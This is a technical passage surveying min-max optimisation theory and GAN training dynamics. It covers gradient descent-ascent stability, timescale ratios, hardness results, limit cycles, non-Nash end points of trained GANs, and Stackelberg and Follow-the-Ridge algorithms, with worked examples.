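When the payoff does curve downwards in y, the max player has a peak to settle on, and it can hold the min player in place if it reaches the peak quickly enough. Suppose each player controls one number, so that the second derivatives A, B and C at a stationary point are single numbers too. For very small steps, GDA behaves like continuous motion, and small deviations u in x and v in y change at the rates

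$$\frac{du}{dt} = -Au - Cv, \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = \tau\,(Cu + Bv)$$

where τ is the timescale ratio. The deviations die out when the trace of this system, −A + τB, is negative and its determinant, τ(C² − AB), is positive.

In the running example, where A = B = −2 and C = 4, the trace is 2 − 2τ and the determinant is 12τ, so (0, 0) attracts GDA only if τ > 1. The min player's curvature pushes x away from the solution at rate 2, and the max player's curvature pulls y toward it at rate 2τ, so the pull must be stronger than the push.

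Because real steps have a finite size, the ratio τ must be larger. In the running example, the determinant of the update matrix is below 1 only if the min player's step η is less than (τ − 1)/(6τ), so with η = 0.1 the ratio must be above 2.5. It must also stay below about 15.7, because beyond that the max player's step is so long that it overshoots its peak by more each time.

The same calculation covers every strict local minimax point when each player controls one number. At such a point, B is negative and the Schur complement A − C²/B is positive, so the determinant is positive and stability depends only on the trace. If A is positive, the point is a local Nash equilibrium and the trace is negative at every ratio, so the point always attracts GDA. If A is negative, the point attracts GDA only when the ratio exceeds A/B. This threshold can be arbitrarily large. For example, it is 100 for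 the strict local minimax point (0, 0) of −100x² + 30xy − y².

So no single ratio works for every payoff, and Jin and colleagues proved this in general. For any fixed ratio, some payoff has a strict local minimax point that doesn't attract GDA. Another has an attracting point that is not a solution for either order of play. Their main theorem on GDA describes what happens as the ratio goes to infinity, again for very small steps:

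- Every strict local minimax point attracts GDA once the ratio is large enough.
- Any point that still attracts GDA at arbitrarily large ratios is either a strict local minimax point or a stationary point where B is singular.

When the step-size ratio τ is large, the max player y nearly finishes responding before the min player x takes its next step, so x follows the slope of the local worst-case function. The eigenvalues split into a fast group, governed by τB, and a slow group, governed by minus the Schur complement. Both groups are stable exactly when the second-derivative test for a strict local minimax point holds.

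A theorem about an infinite ratio is of limited use for choosing step sizes. *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* (Fiez and Ratliff, 2020) proves a version with a finite ratio. If neither B nor the Schur complement is singular at a stationary point, the point attracts GDA for every ratio above some finite τ* if and only if it is a strict local minimax point. The existence of a finite threshold for each such point already follows from how Jin and colleagues define their limit, and Fiez and Ratliff note that control theorists had long known the limiting result for general systems with a fast and a slow part. The paper's main additions are an exact way to compute τ* and rates of convergence, including for the noisy gradients of ordinary training.

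The threshold τ* is the step-size ratio τ at which the system is on the edge of stability, where either one eigenvalue is zero or two eigenvalues add up to zero. At that ratio, a larger matrix whose eigenvalues are the sums of pairs of the original ones has determinant zero. This makes τ* the largest positive real eigenvalue of another matrix that does not depend on τ, or zero if it has none. In one example with two numbers per player, GDA with equal step sizes moves away from a strict local minimax point, but the point becomes attracting once the ratio passes 2.

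Conversely, they proved that if a point attracts GDA at equal step sizes but is not a strict local minimax point, and neither B nor the Schur complement is singular there, it becomes unstable above some finite step-size ratio τ. One example is the payoff x² + 2xy + y²/2, a scaled-down part of another payoff they used. At (0, 0) the max player is at its worst choice, since the payoff curves upwards in y. The trace of the GDA Jacobian is −2 + τ, so the point attracts GDA when τ is below 2 and repels it when τ is above 2. The next section covers how often training ends at such points.

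For neural networks, nobody can calculate the threshold, so it is mostly useful as a reason to let the max player learn faster. The matrix in the calculation has as many rows as the number of generator weights times the number of discriminator weights, and its entries are second derivatives at a solution that training has not yet found. The guarantee is also local, so it applies only to training that starts close enough to the solution. It also excludes singular B, as in −x² + xy and xy.

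The ratio still matters in GAN training. Jin and colleagues point out that, for small steps, a ratio of τ is essentially equivalent to taking τ ascent steps for each descent step, so GAN trainers who use extra discriminator steps are raising the ratio. Fiez and Ratliff trained GANs on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA, a set of photographs of faces, and found that the ratio markedly affected performance. It also traded off against a common form of regularisation, a penalty on the discriminator's gradient. Fiez and Ratliff proved that, under assumptions common in GAN theory, the equilibrium of the penalised game attracts GDA at every ratio, so the penalty can make the ratio less critical.

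### Payoffs that defeat every gradient method

The discussion so far covers how GDA behaves near a particular point, but getting near a solution in the first place can be hard for any algorithm. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, were the first to prove that this is much harder than the corresponding problem in minimisation.

They set a modest target. A pair (x*, y*) is an approximate local solution, with tolerance ε and radius δ, if

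$$f(x^*, y^*) < f(x, y^*) + \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad f(x^*, y^*) > f(x^*, y) - \varepsilon$$

for every allowed x and y within δ of x* and y*. Neither player can gain as much as ε by a move of at most δ while the other stands still. This is an approximate version of a local Nash equilibrium, not of a local minimax point.

The problem's difficulty depends on the radius δ. If δ is less than ε/G, where G bounds the slope of f, no move that short can change the payoff by ε, so every point is a solution. If δ is as large as the whole region, a solution may not exist, and deciding whether one does is NP-hard. One example without a solution is (x − y)² with both variables between 0 and 1. The min player wants x to match y and the max player wants y far from x, so at every point at least one of them can gain ⅛ or more.

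In between, when δ is below √(2ε/L), where L bounds how quickly the gradient changes, a solution always exists. The proof applies Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to one step of GDA followed by projection back into the allowed region. The theorem guarantees that a continuous map from a closed, bounded convex region to itself leaves at least one point unmoved. Finding an approximate local solution in this range is computationally equivalent to finding a point that GDA barely moves.

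Such a point can be a poor solution. In (x − y)², every pair with x = y qualifies, though y = x is the max player's worst choice. With ε = 0.01, the radius must be below about 0.07, and a move that short gains the max player less than 0.005. This weakness makes the hardness result stronger. Bernasconi and colleagues stress that local Nash equilibria and local minimax points must both satisfy the first-order condition. If an algorithm can't find even the points that satisfy this condition quickly, it can't be counted on to find the better ones.

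Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding an approximate local solution in this range is PPAD-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in the class PPAD. In a typical PPAD problem, we are given a description of an enormous collection of one-way paths and the start of one of them, and the task is to find another place where a path starts or ends. Such a place must exist, but nobody knows a fast way to find one. Following the path from the given start always works, but the path may be exponentially long.

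Their other result is that an algorithm that can only query the value and gradient of f at points it chooses needs a number of queries exponential in at least one of 1/ε, G, L and the number of variables d. The number is exponential in d even when 1/ε, 1/δ, G and L all grow polynomially with d. This result doesn't rely on any unproved assumption about complexity classes. For minimisation in the same setting, projected gradient descent needs a number of queries proportional to L/ε.

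Long paths along which the players take turns improving their own objectives illustrate the missing progress measure. If both players lower f, its value at a point shows how far along the path that point is. If one lowers f and the other raises it, the same few values can recur on every stretch, so they don't show where on the path a point is.

The theorem's proof relies on joint constraints, under which the moves open to one player depend on the other's position. This assumption matters for GANs and adversarial training. Bernasconi and Castiglioni explain that the proof uses payoffs of the form F(x)·(x − y), with a constraint that keeps x and y close together. The slope in x is then roughly F(x) and the slope in y is −F(x), so when x descends and y ascends, both move in the direction −F(x). The pair behaves like a single point following an arbitrary vector field, and finding where such a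 point comes to rest is PPAD-hard. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) extended the hardness to bilinear payoffs, which contain only products of an x variable and a y variable, for games in which the two players face different constraints.

The hardness results for joint constraints did not settle adversarial training, where the bounds on the perturbations don't depend on the classifier's weights, or GANs, where the two networks' weights vary independently. There was some reason to hope these problems were easier, because the hardness with joint constraints holds for payoffs that are concave in y, and those payoffs are tractable with separate constraints.

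Bernasconi and Castiglioni closed the gap in February 2026 with the PPAD-hardness proof mentioned in the first section, which gives each variable its own interval. Without the constraint that kept x and y together, they control the players through the payoff, which encodes a logical circuit. Each node of the circuit stands for 1 if its x and y variables are far apart and for 0 if they are close. At a solution, either all the nodes are consistent, which solves one PPAD-hard problem, or x and y are close at a node where they should be far apart. In the second case, the old construction applies, and the point solves another PPAD-hard problem encoded in that node.

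Their proof assumes that the algorithm has the formula for f, and its conclusion holds only if PPAD problems have no fast algorithm. In May, Bernasconi and colleagues removed the PPAD condition with the exponential bound on queries described earlier. That bound applies even to algorithms that do unlimited computation between queries, so it rules out methods that need few gradients but long calculations.

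*CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, from October, shows that some difficulty remains even when each player controls a single variable. In the worst case, any deterministic algorithm needs a number of queries that grows at least in proportion to 1/√ε, so two more digits of accuracy raise that minimum tenfold. In single-variable minimisation, bisection needs only a fixed number of queries for each extra digit. The difference matters little to people who train networks, because they don't need many digits. The exponential growth with the number of variables is more worrying for them.

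These results are consistent with the theorems on the timescale ratio. Fiez and Ratliff prove that GDA converges once it is close to a strict local minimax point, while the hardness theorems concern getting that close from an arbitrary start on worst-case payoffs.

### New algorithms or new solution concepts

Zhang and colleagues concluded that the field may need new algorithms and also needs to consider solution concepts other than global and local minimax points. They warn that the usual way of designing algorithms can mislead, because researchers often study a method in the limit of very small steps, as in the calculation of the threshold for τ above. On −x² + xy, extragradient works only when the max player's step stays large, so an analysis in that limit would wrongly rule it out. They also argue that standard gradient methods can't be expected to reach all the minimax points of a game,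 so the points that training does reach may need their own solution concept.

The calculations in this section support the two recommendations to different degrees. In the running example, GDA only needs a larger ratio. On −x² + xy and xy, the solution is stationary, so a better algorithm could converge to it. On −y⁴/4 + y²/2 − xy, the solution is not stationary, so a method that stops only at stationary points cannot stop there, however well it is tuned. Either the method has to search for distant peaks, or the goal has to change.

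Local robust points, a new concept that Zhang and colleagues propose, would not help with that last case. They include all the local minimax points, but they are also stationary, so (0, 1) and (0, −1) are not among them. The hardness results are a separate reason to look beyond stationary points, since they apply to any concept that requires stationarity. *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* points to recent proposals that avoid the hardness. These are modelled on correlated equilibrium, in which the players' choices are random and may depend on each other.

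The argument for new solution concepts rests on small payoffs that researchers constructed by hand, which is its weak point. These examples are enough to prove that GDA can miss minimax points, but not that it does so when a GAN or a robust classifier fails to train well.

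## What gradient training settles on instead

When GDA does not reach a minimax point of a payoff, it may converge to another stationary point or keep circling forever. Researchers have constructed small payoffs that produce each outcome. In 2020, three groups also examined where GAN training ends up.

### Stable points that are not Nash equilibria

In 2018, Daskalakis and Panageas, in *The Limit Points of (Optimistic) Gradient Descent in Min-Max Optimization*, compared the points that attract GDA with the local Nash equilibria, which they call local min-max points. They gave both players the same step size and made it as small as necessary. They proved that every local Nash equilibrium is then stable under GDA, unless some nearby deviations rotate around it without shrinking, as they do in xy. The converse is false, and their counterexample is

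$$f(x, y) = -\tfrac18 x^2 - \tfrac12 y^2 + \tfrac35 xy$$

GDA converges to (0, 0) when it starts nearby. But (0, 0) is not a Nash equilibrium, because with y fixed at 0 the payoff is −x²/8, which the min player can lower by moving x in either direction.

Still, (0, 0) is a reasonable solution, even though the Nash definition excludes it. The max player's best response to x is y = 0.6x, which makes the payoff 0.055x², so (0, 0) is a strict local minimax point. But with equal step sizes, GDA reaches a wrong solution for the last section's payoff x² + 2xy + y²/2, where the max player ends at its worst nearby choice.

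Daskalakis and Panageas also studied optimistic GDA, in which each player moves along twice its current gradient minus its previous one. It converges on xy, where GDA does not. For small steps, every point stable under GDA is also stable under optimistic GDA, so optimistic GDA with equal step sizes also converges to the bad point of x² + 2xy + y²/2.

### Hidden games

In a GAN, the players adjust weights, but the payoff depends only on what the two networks output. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras (2019), in *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent*, built this into a class of payoffs that they call hidden bilinear games. In the simplest version, the min player's weights x determine a probability a(x), the max player's weights y determine a probability b(y), and the payoff, up to a constant, is

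$$f(x, y) = v\,(a(x) - p)(b(y) - q)$$

In matching pennies, for example, each player shows heads or tails, and the max player wins if the coins match. If a and b are the players' probabilities of showing heads, then v = 4 and p = q = ½, and the solution is for both players to show heads half the time.

For very small steps, the probabilities change at the rates

$$\frac{da}{dt} = -v\,\|\nabla a\|^2\,(b - q), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = v\,\|\nabla b\|^2\,(a - p)$$

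Flokas and colleagues found a quantity that stays constant under these equations:

$$H = \int_p^a \frac{z - p}{\|\nabla a\|^2}\,dz + \int_q^b \frac{z - q}{\|\nabla b\|^2}\,dz$$

The rate of change of H is −v(a − p)(b − q) + v(b − q)(a − p), which is zero, so H stays constant during training. Since H is zero at the solution and positive everywhere else, training that starts away from the solution never reaches it. If both gradients had length 1, H would be half the squared distance from the solution and the path would be a circle, as it is for xy.

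Flokas and colleagues proved that the path is a closed loop if the starting point is "safe". This means that neither network starts at a stationary point of its own output, and that each can reach its solution value, p or q, by following its own gradient uphill or downhill. When each player has more than two strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, the path may not close. If the probabilities are sigmoid functions of the weights (S-shaped curves between 0 and 1), almost every path still returns arbitrarily close to its starting point again and again. Taking finite steps doesn't bring the path to the solution, because with sigmoids H never decreases from one step to the next.

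An unsafe start can lead to a false solution, and Flokas and colleagues show how to construct one. Suppose that in matching pennies a(x) has a local minimum of 0.3 and b(y) has a local minimum of 0.7, both with positive curvature. At that pair the payoff is 4 × (−0.2) × 0.2 = −0.16. The min player would gain by lowering a and the max player by lowering b, but both functions are already at local minima. The payoff curves upwards in x and downwards in y, so the pair is a strict local Nash equilibrium, and it attracts GDA at every timescale ratio.

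But if b can reach 0 for some distant choice of weights, the max player could get 4 × (−0.2) × (−0.5) = 0.4 there, compared with a payoff of 0 at the solution of matching pennies. So a point can pass every local test in this field and still be a poor answer to the game between the networks. Flokas and colleagues suggest that bad local optima of the individual networks may be a major source of false equilibria in GANs, and that work on networks with more weights than they need, which can reach global optima, may offer a remedy.

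### A cycle that attracts training

The loops in hidden games are fragile. Each start has its own loop, none of them attracts its neighbours, and a small change to the payoff can destroy them all. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The Limits of Min-Max Optimization Algorithms*, constructed a sturdier cycle by making a small change to xy:

$$f(x, y) = xy + \varepsilon\left(\frac{y^2}{2} - \frac{y^4}{4}\right)$$

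where ε is a small positive number. With ε = 1 and the sign of x reversed, this is −y⁴/4 + y²/2 − xy from the last section. As there, the global minimax points (0, 1) and (0, −1) are not stationary, and the only stationary point, (0, 0), repels GDA.

For very small steps and equal step sizes, GDA follows

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -y, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x + \varepsilon(y - y^3)$$

Let r be the distance from (0, 0). The terms in xy cancel, so r²/2 changes at the rate

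$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\frac{r^2}{2} = -xy + xy + \varepsilon(y^2 - y^4) = \varepsilon(y^2 - y^4)$$

When ε is small, each lap is nearly a circle of radius r. Over such a lap y² averages r²/2 and y⁴ averages 3r⁴/8, so the average rate is

$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{r^2}{2} - \frac{3r^4}{8}\right) = \frac{\varepsilon r^2}{2}\left(1 - \frac{3r^2}{4}\right)$$

This is positive when r² is below 4/3 and negative when it is above. Paths that start inside the circle of radius √(4/3), about 1.15, spiral outwards, those that start outside it spiral inwards, and both approach a cycle close to that circle. With ε = 0.01, a path near (0, 0) gets about 3% further away on each lap. On the cycle, training passes within about 0.15 of both global minimax points on every lap without stopping at either.

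Speeding up the max player changes the cycle's shape but does not remove it. Differentiating the second equation and substituting the first gives the van der Pol equation, a standard model of self-sustaining oscillation, which has exactly one attracting cycle for every positive ε. Giving the max player a timescale ratio of τ has the same effect as replacing ε by ε√τ, which is also positive.

Other methods can converge to the same cycle. Hsieh and colleagues proved that when step sizes shrink towards zero at a suitable rate, many methods have the same attracting sets as GDA, including optimistic GDA, extragradient, and GDA with alternating updates or several max-player steps for each min-player step. A method that starts close enough to an attracting cycle, with small enough steps, converges to it with probability arbitrarily close to 1, even with noisy gradients. Extragradient takes a trial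 step, then updates from the original point using the gradient at the trial point. It solves xy, but its advantage over GDA comes from a correction that vanishes as the steps shrink, while the effect of ε doesn't.

With a fixed step, extragradient's inward pull near (0, 0) is roughly proportional to the step size, and the outward push is proportional to ε. With ε = 0.01 and a step of 0.1, the pull is stronger, so extragradient converges to (0, 0) when started nearby. This is no improvement, because the max player could raise the payoff there by moving in either direction.

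Hsieh and colleagues also give an example where an unstable cycle surrounds a stable point and repels training that approaches from outside. The payoff is x(y − 0.45) + g(x) − g(y), where g(z) = z²/4 − z⁴/2 + z⁶/6. The stable point, near (0.08, 0.4), isn't a local minimax point, because the payoff's second derivative in y there is about +0.37, which puts the max player at a local minimum. Their description of it as the desirable solution is therefore doubtful. The example still shows that a stable point can be almost impossible to reach from most starts. Adam, the adaptive optimiser that GAN trainers commonly use, also failed on both payoffs in their tests.

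When Hsieh and colleagues wrote, it was an open question whether such cycles occur in full-scale GAN training, and they did not claim that cycles are the main reason GANs fail.

### Freezing the discriminator

A direct way to check whether a trained GAN is at a Nash equilibrium is to freeze one player and keep training the other. At a Nash equilibrium, the generator can't lower the payoff while the discriminator is fixed.

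Farnia and Ozdaglar ran this test in February 2020 on three kinds of GAN. The first was the original GAN with spectral normalisation, which rescales the discriminator's weights to limit how sharply its output can change. The other two were Wasserstein GANs that enforce a similar limit, one by clipping the weights and one by penalising steep gradients. They trained each with a standard convolutional design on MNIST and on CelebA for 200,000 generator steps, then froze the discriminator and trained the generator for 10,000 more steps with the same optimiser.

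In all six runs the payoff fell rapidly from the start and the generated images completely lost their quality, so the end points were not Nash equilibria. The collapse also shows that a trained discriminator gives useful scores only for images close to those the generator currently makes. Once the discriminator stops learning, the generator can find images that score well but look nothing like the data.

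The test does not show that training had reached a wrong answer. In the running example, −x² + 4xy − y², the minimax point (0, 0) attracts GDA if the max player learns fast enough. But if we freeze y at 0 and start the min player at x = 0.01, it keeps moving away from the solution and the payoff falls without limit. A trained GAN at a minimax point could fail in the same way. So could a GAN that was still circling or had not finished training, since the generator can lower the payoff wherever its gradient isn't zero. Farnia and Ozdaglar repeated the test with a modified payoff that lets the discriminator respond a little, and a later section discusses that result.

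### Curvature and rotation in trained GANs

Distinguishing these possibilities requires looking at the gradients and second derivatives around the end point. Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2020) did this in *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks* for GANs trained on three datasets: numbers drawn from a mixture of two Gaussians, MNIST and CIFAR10. On each dataset they used both the non-saturating generator loss that Goodfellow and colleagues recommended and the Wasserstein loss with a gradient penalty. They trained on the mixture with extragradient, because plain gradient descent was unstable even there, and on the images with a version of Adam that includes an extragradient step.

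To detect rotation, they drew a straight line from the initial weights to the best weights found in training and extended it slightly past them. They computed the cosine of the angle between this line and the two players' combined gradient at points along the line. If the end point only attracts, the cosine changes sign there. If training only circles the end point, the gradient is at right angles to the line except close to the end, where the cosine has a bump. Every GAN they examined had the bump. Most also had the sign change, which indicates both attraction and rotation. The Wasserstein GAN on the mixture had only the bump, as expected from nearly pure rotation.

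They confirmed this with the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of the combined gradient. Its eigenvalues have imaginary parts where training rotates and positive real parts where small deviations shrink. The imaginary parts were large. The real parts were mostly positive, so most end points appeared to be stable. The Wasserstein GAN on the mixture had some negative real parts but performed about as well as the stable models.

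The main result of Berard and colleagues is that the generator was always at a saddle of its own loss. With the discriminator held fixed, the loss curved upwards in some directions and downwards in others. This rules out a local Nash equilibrium, where neither player's own loss can curve downwards in any direction. (A saddle point of the game is another name for a Nash equilibrium and is unrelated to this kind of saddle.) The models still performed well. On CIFAR10, their Inception scores, which reward recognisable and varied images, were 7.33 with the loss of Goodfellow and colleagues and 7.65 with the Wasserstein loss. Berard and colleagues therefore question whether a good generator needs a Nash equilibrium.

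They explain how such a point can be stable with a small game in which the generator has two weights, w₁ and w₂, and the discriminator has one, d. The two losses are not opposites:

$$L_G = (w_2 - d\,w_1 - 1)^2 - \tfrac12 (w_1 + d\,w_2 - 1)^2, \qquad L_D = d\,(5w_1 + 4w_2 - 9)$$

Each player lowers its own loss, and the stationary point is w₁ = w₂ = 1 with d = 0. If d stays at 0, the generator can lower its loss by moving w₁ away from 1 in either direction. Suppose it raises w₁ by a small amount u. The slope of the discriminator's loss in d is now 5u, so the discriminator lowers d to −e. The slope of the generator's loss in w₁ is then approximately e − u, so the generator moves back once e exceeds u. Berard and colleagues compare this to a ball on a rotating saddle, which stays in the middle if the saddle turns fast enough.

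Their evidence against Nash equilibria is stronger than their evidence for stability. Computing every eigenvalue for a neural network takes a lot of computation, so they computed only the largest ones, for instance the top 20 for each player's curvature on the image datasets. One clearly negative eigenvalue is enough to rule out a nearby Nash equilibrium, but positive ones don't establish stability, because some of the eigenvalues they didn't compute could be negative. They describe the gradients at the end points as quite small, but their plots for the image datasets show gradient norms of around 100 or more, so these models may not have been very close to a stationary point. The Jacobian also describes plain gradient steps at equal learning rates, whereas the training used an adaptive optimiser and different rates for the two players. With ordinary Adam, training sometimes ended at unstable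 points.

The measurements also don't show whether the end points are minimax points. A point can be a saddle of the generator's loss and still be a local minimax point, and Berard and colleagues didn't compute the Schur complement, which is required for the second-derivative test.

The exception is the CIFAR10 model trained with the loss of Goodfellow and colleagues. Its discriminator was at a saddle point of its own loss as well, so some small change to its parameters would have lowered that loss. This cannot happen at a local minimax point or at a differential Stackelberg equilibrium, the equivalent for games that are not zero-sum. So at least one well-performing GAN ended near a point that is not a solution for either order of play.

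### The same GAN with three algorithms

Training from the same starting point can also end differently depending on the algorithm. *Limiting Behaviors of Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization via Continuous-Time Systems* (Grimmer, Lu and colleagues, 2020) showed this with a GAN small enough to analyse. Its data are the 50,000 CIFAR10 training images. The generator adds random noise to a fixed vector of 3,072 numbers, one for each colour value in an image. The discriminator applies an S-shaped curve to a weighted sum of the image's values. The point where the generator's vector and the discriminator's weights are all zero is approximately stationary, and there the discriminator outputs ½ for every image.

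When started near that point with a step size of 0.2 and batches of 10 samples, GDA spiralled outwards, alternating GDA settled into a stable cycle around the point, and extragradient converged to it.

All three algorithms follow the same path in the limit of very small steps, so the differences come from the size of the step. Grimmer and colleagues added the next-order correction. For step size η, and with A, B and C the second derivatives in x, in y and mixed, GDA approaches a stationary point at a steady rate if

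$$A + \tfrac{\eta}{2}(A^2 - CC^\top) \succ 0 \quad\text{and}\quad -B + \tfrac{\eta}{2}(B^2 - C^\top C) \succ 0$$

Extragradient reverses the sign in front of η/2 in both conditions. So interaction between the players, measured by C, pushes GDA away from the point and pulls extragradient towards it. For the objective xy, where A and B are zero and C is 1, the first condition gives −η/2 for GDA and +η/2 for extragradient.

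Trainers can also add a penalty of α/2 times the squared norm of the generator's weights and subtract the same penalty on the discriminator's weights, which adds α to A and to −B. For xy with a step size of 0.2, an α slightly above 0.1 is enough for GDA to converge. In the CIFAR10 experiment, GDA's outward spiral became a stable cycle as α grew. The cycle then shrank and collapsed to a point at some α between 0.4 and 0.6. Grimmer and colleagues proved that a broad class of GANs changes from cycling to convergence in this way, which is called a Hopf bifurcation.

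In the experiment, extragradient converged to a GAN whose generator outputs noise and whose discriminator can't tell that noise from photographs. The generator can only shift noise and so can't produce a realistic picture, which makes the experiment evidence about algorithms more than about image generation.

All the GAN measurements in this section date from 2020. They don't cover the current use of discriminators to speed up diffusion models, where the generator starts from an already trained network.

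### When a GAN has no Nash equilibrium

However, Nagarajan and Kolter proved in 2017 that GDA is locally stable for the original GAN and for a regularised Wasserstein GAN. If this held in practice, training that came close to the equilibrium would stay there. Berard and colleagues object that the proof relies on unrealistic assumptions, in particular that the generator can match the real distribution exactly.

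Farnia and Ozdaglar object to the assumption for two further reasons. Training uses a finite set of samples, so a generator that matched them exactly would only have memorised them. Practitioners also regularise their generators, which prevents an exact match. In Farnia and Ozdaglar's experiments, the estimated distance between the real and generated data never reached zero.

Farnia and Ozdaglar prove that some GANs have no Nash equilibrium when the data follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ above 1 in every direction. The generator computes Wz + u from standard normal noise z, and regularisation keeps the matrix W from stretching any direction by a factor of more than 1. The generator can therefore shift its samples anywhere but cannot spread them as widely as the data. The theorem covers the original GAN with an unrestricted discriminator, if the noise has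 as many dimensions as the data. It also covers a Wasserstein GAN based on squared distance and, in one dimension, the ordinary Wasserstein GAN.

In the one-dimensional Wasserstein case, let σ be 2, so the real samples are 2z, and let the generator produce wz + u with w between −1 and 1. Its best choice is w = 1 and u = 0, which centres the samples correctly and spreads them as widely as possible. The real samples are still more spread out, so the best discriminator is D(s) = |s|, the distance of a sample s from the centre. The payoff is the average of |s| over the real samples, about 1.60, minus its average over the generated samples, about 0.80.

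If the discriminator is frozen, the generator can raise the scores of its samples by moving all the samples in one direction. With u = 3, their average score is about 3.00 and the payoff falls from 0.80 to about −1.40, but the true Wasserstein distance between the real and generated samples rises from 0.80 to 3.00. The lower payoff is better for the generator even though its samples are worse, as happened in the six frozen-discriminator runs.

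The same argument works for every generator in this family. For any w and u, the best discriminator's score is convex, with slope −1 far to the left and slope 1 far to the right. With the discriminator fixed, the generator's average score is therefore convex in u, and the payoff is concave in u. A nonconstant concave payoff has no minimum when u can take any value, so the generator can always gain by shifting its samples, and no pair is a Nash equilibrium. The proof for the original GAN uses the same idea with a different score function.

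A game can have an equilibrium even when the generator is imperfect. Farnia and Ozdaglar also consider data with σ below 1 and a generator that must stretch the noise by a factor of at least 1, so its samples are too spread out. In one dimension, the best discriminator against w = 1 and u = 0 is D(s) = −|s|, which gives higher scores to samples nearer the centre. Shifting the samples or spreading them further would only lower the generator's average score, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

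When the samples are too narrow, w = 1 and u = 0 is still the generator's best choice against a discriminator that responds, and D(s) = |s| is the discriminator's best response. So the pair is a global minimax point, even though the game has no Nash equilibrium.

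## Algorithms designed to reach local minimax points

A GAN can have a global minimax point but no Nash equilibrium, as in Farnia and Ozdaglar's example of a generator whose samples are too narrow. This is one reason to keep minimax points as the goal and replace gradient descent ascent with a method that can reach them. Below, α₁ and α₂ are the step sizes of the min and max players. A and B are again the second derivatives in x and y, and C is the mixed second derivative.

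### Differentiating through the follower's response

GDA computes the min player's slope as if y will not move. Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff, in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, use the slope along the follower's response instead. Let r(x) be the max player's local best response, so that ∇ᵧf(x, r(x)) = 0. This slope must stay at zero as x changes, which gives Cᵀ + B r′(x) = 0, or r′(x) = −B⁻¹Cᵀ. By the chain rule, the slope of f(x, r(x)) is then

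$$\nabla_x f - C B^{-1}\nabla_y f$$

This is the Stackelberg gradient. The leader descends along it while the follower takes ordinary gradient ascent steps. When y is a best response, ∇ᵧf is zero and the formula reduces to ∇ₓf, in agreement with Danskin's theorem.

In the running example, −x² + 4xy − y², the ordinary slope in x is −2x + 4y and the correction is 2(4x − 2y) = 8x − 4y. Their sum is 6x for every y, which is the slope of the worst-case function 3x². Starting from (1, 0) with a step size of 0.1, GDA moves x to 1.2, away from the solution, while a Stackelberg gradient step moves it to 0.4.

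The total is exact for every y only because the payoff is quadratic. For other payoffs it is accurate only when y is near its best response, so the leader still has to learn more slowly than the follower. But the ratio of step sizes no longer determines which points are stable. Near a stationary point, the corrected motion of x does not depend on y to first order, and for small steps stability depends only on the eigenvalues of B and of the Schur complement A − CB⁻¹Cᵀ. The second-derivative test for a strict local minimax point uses the same two matrices, so where B is invertible, the method's stable points are exactly the strict local minimax points. GDA has this property only in the limit of a large timescale ratio.

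Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff also proved that the method converges with noisy gradients if training starts near a solution and stays bounded, the noise averages to zero, and the leader's steps shrink faster than the follower's. The guarantee is weaker when the two losses are not exact opposites, as with the generator loss that Goodfellow and colleagues recommended, and the method can then also converge to points that are not Stackelberg equilibria.

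In their GAN experiments, the leader's correction removed the rotation, and training quickly reached a satisfactory result at learning rates where ordinary simultaneous training cycled. Ordinary training also sometimes converged to Stackelberg equilibria that were not Nash equilibria, and both networks performed well at those points. An older method, the unrolled GAN, approximates the same correction without inverting B. Its generator differentiates through k simulated discriminator updates, and as k grows, the method's stationary points become those of the Stackelberg method.

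### Follow-the-Ridge

Wang, Zhang and Ba (2019), in *On Solving Minimax Optimization Locally*, correct the follower's step instead of the leader's. They call the curve y = r(x) a ridge, because the payoff falls away from it in the directions of y. If the pair is on the ridge, the max player's slope is zero, so a GDA step changes only x and takes the pair off the ridge. To stay on it, y has to move by r′(x) times the change in x, which adds one term to the follower's update:

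$$x \leftarrow x - \alpha_1\nabla_x f, \qquad y \leftarrow y + \alpha_2\nabla_y f + \alpha_1 B^{-1}C^\top\nabla_x f$$

In the running example, the ridge is y = 2x. From (1, 2) with both step sizes at 0.1, GDA moves to (0.4, 2), while Follow-the-Ridge moves to (0.4, 0.8), which is still on the ridge. From (1, 0), both methods first move x in the wrong direction, to 1.2, but Follow-the-Ridge reduces the distance from the ridge, |y − 2x|, from 2 to 1.6, while GDA leaves it at 2.

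Near a stationary point, the update has the same eigenvalues as one with the Stackelberg gradient, so both methods are attracted to the same strict local minimax points. Wang and colleagues proved this for their method, assuming B is invertible. All the eigenvalues are real, so the method does not rotate around a solution, and ordinary momentum speeds it up as it does in minimisation. For games that are not zero-sum, Wang and colleagues also combined the follower's correction with the leader's Stackelberg gradient. This combination can converge only to local Stackelberg equilibria, whereas the leader's correction alone can converge to other points.

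In tests on small payoffs, Follow-the-Ridge converged on −3x² + 4xy − y², whose minimax point is (0, 0), while GDA, optimistic GDA and extragradient all diverged. On 3x² + 4xy + y², where y = 0 is the max player's worst response to x = 0, every method tested except Follow-the-Ridge converged to (0, 0).

Both corrections contain B⁻¹, which accounts for most of their computation. B has a row and a column for every discriminator weight, so with a million weights it has a trillion entries. Wang and colleagues avoided storing it by using conjugate gradient, an iterative solver that needs only products of B with vectors. Each product takes about as much compute as a few gradients. Conjugate gradient requires a matrix with no negative eigenvalues, and during training B can have eigenvalues of both signs, so they multiplied both sides of the equation by B and solved it with B². This doubles the products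 per iteration. It also squares the ratio between the largest and smallest curvatures, which can slow the solver considerably.

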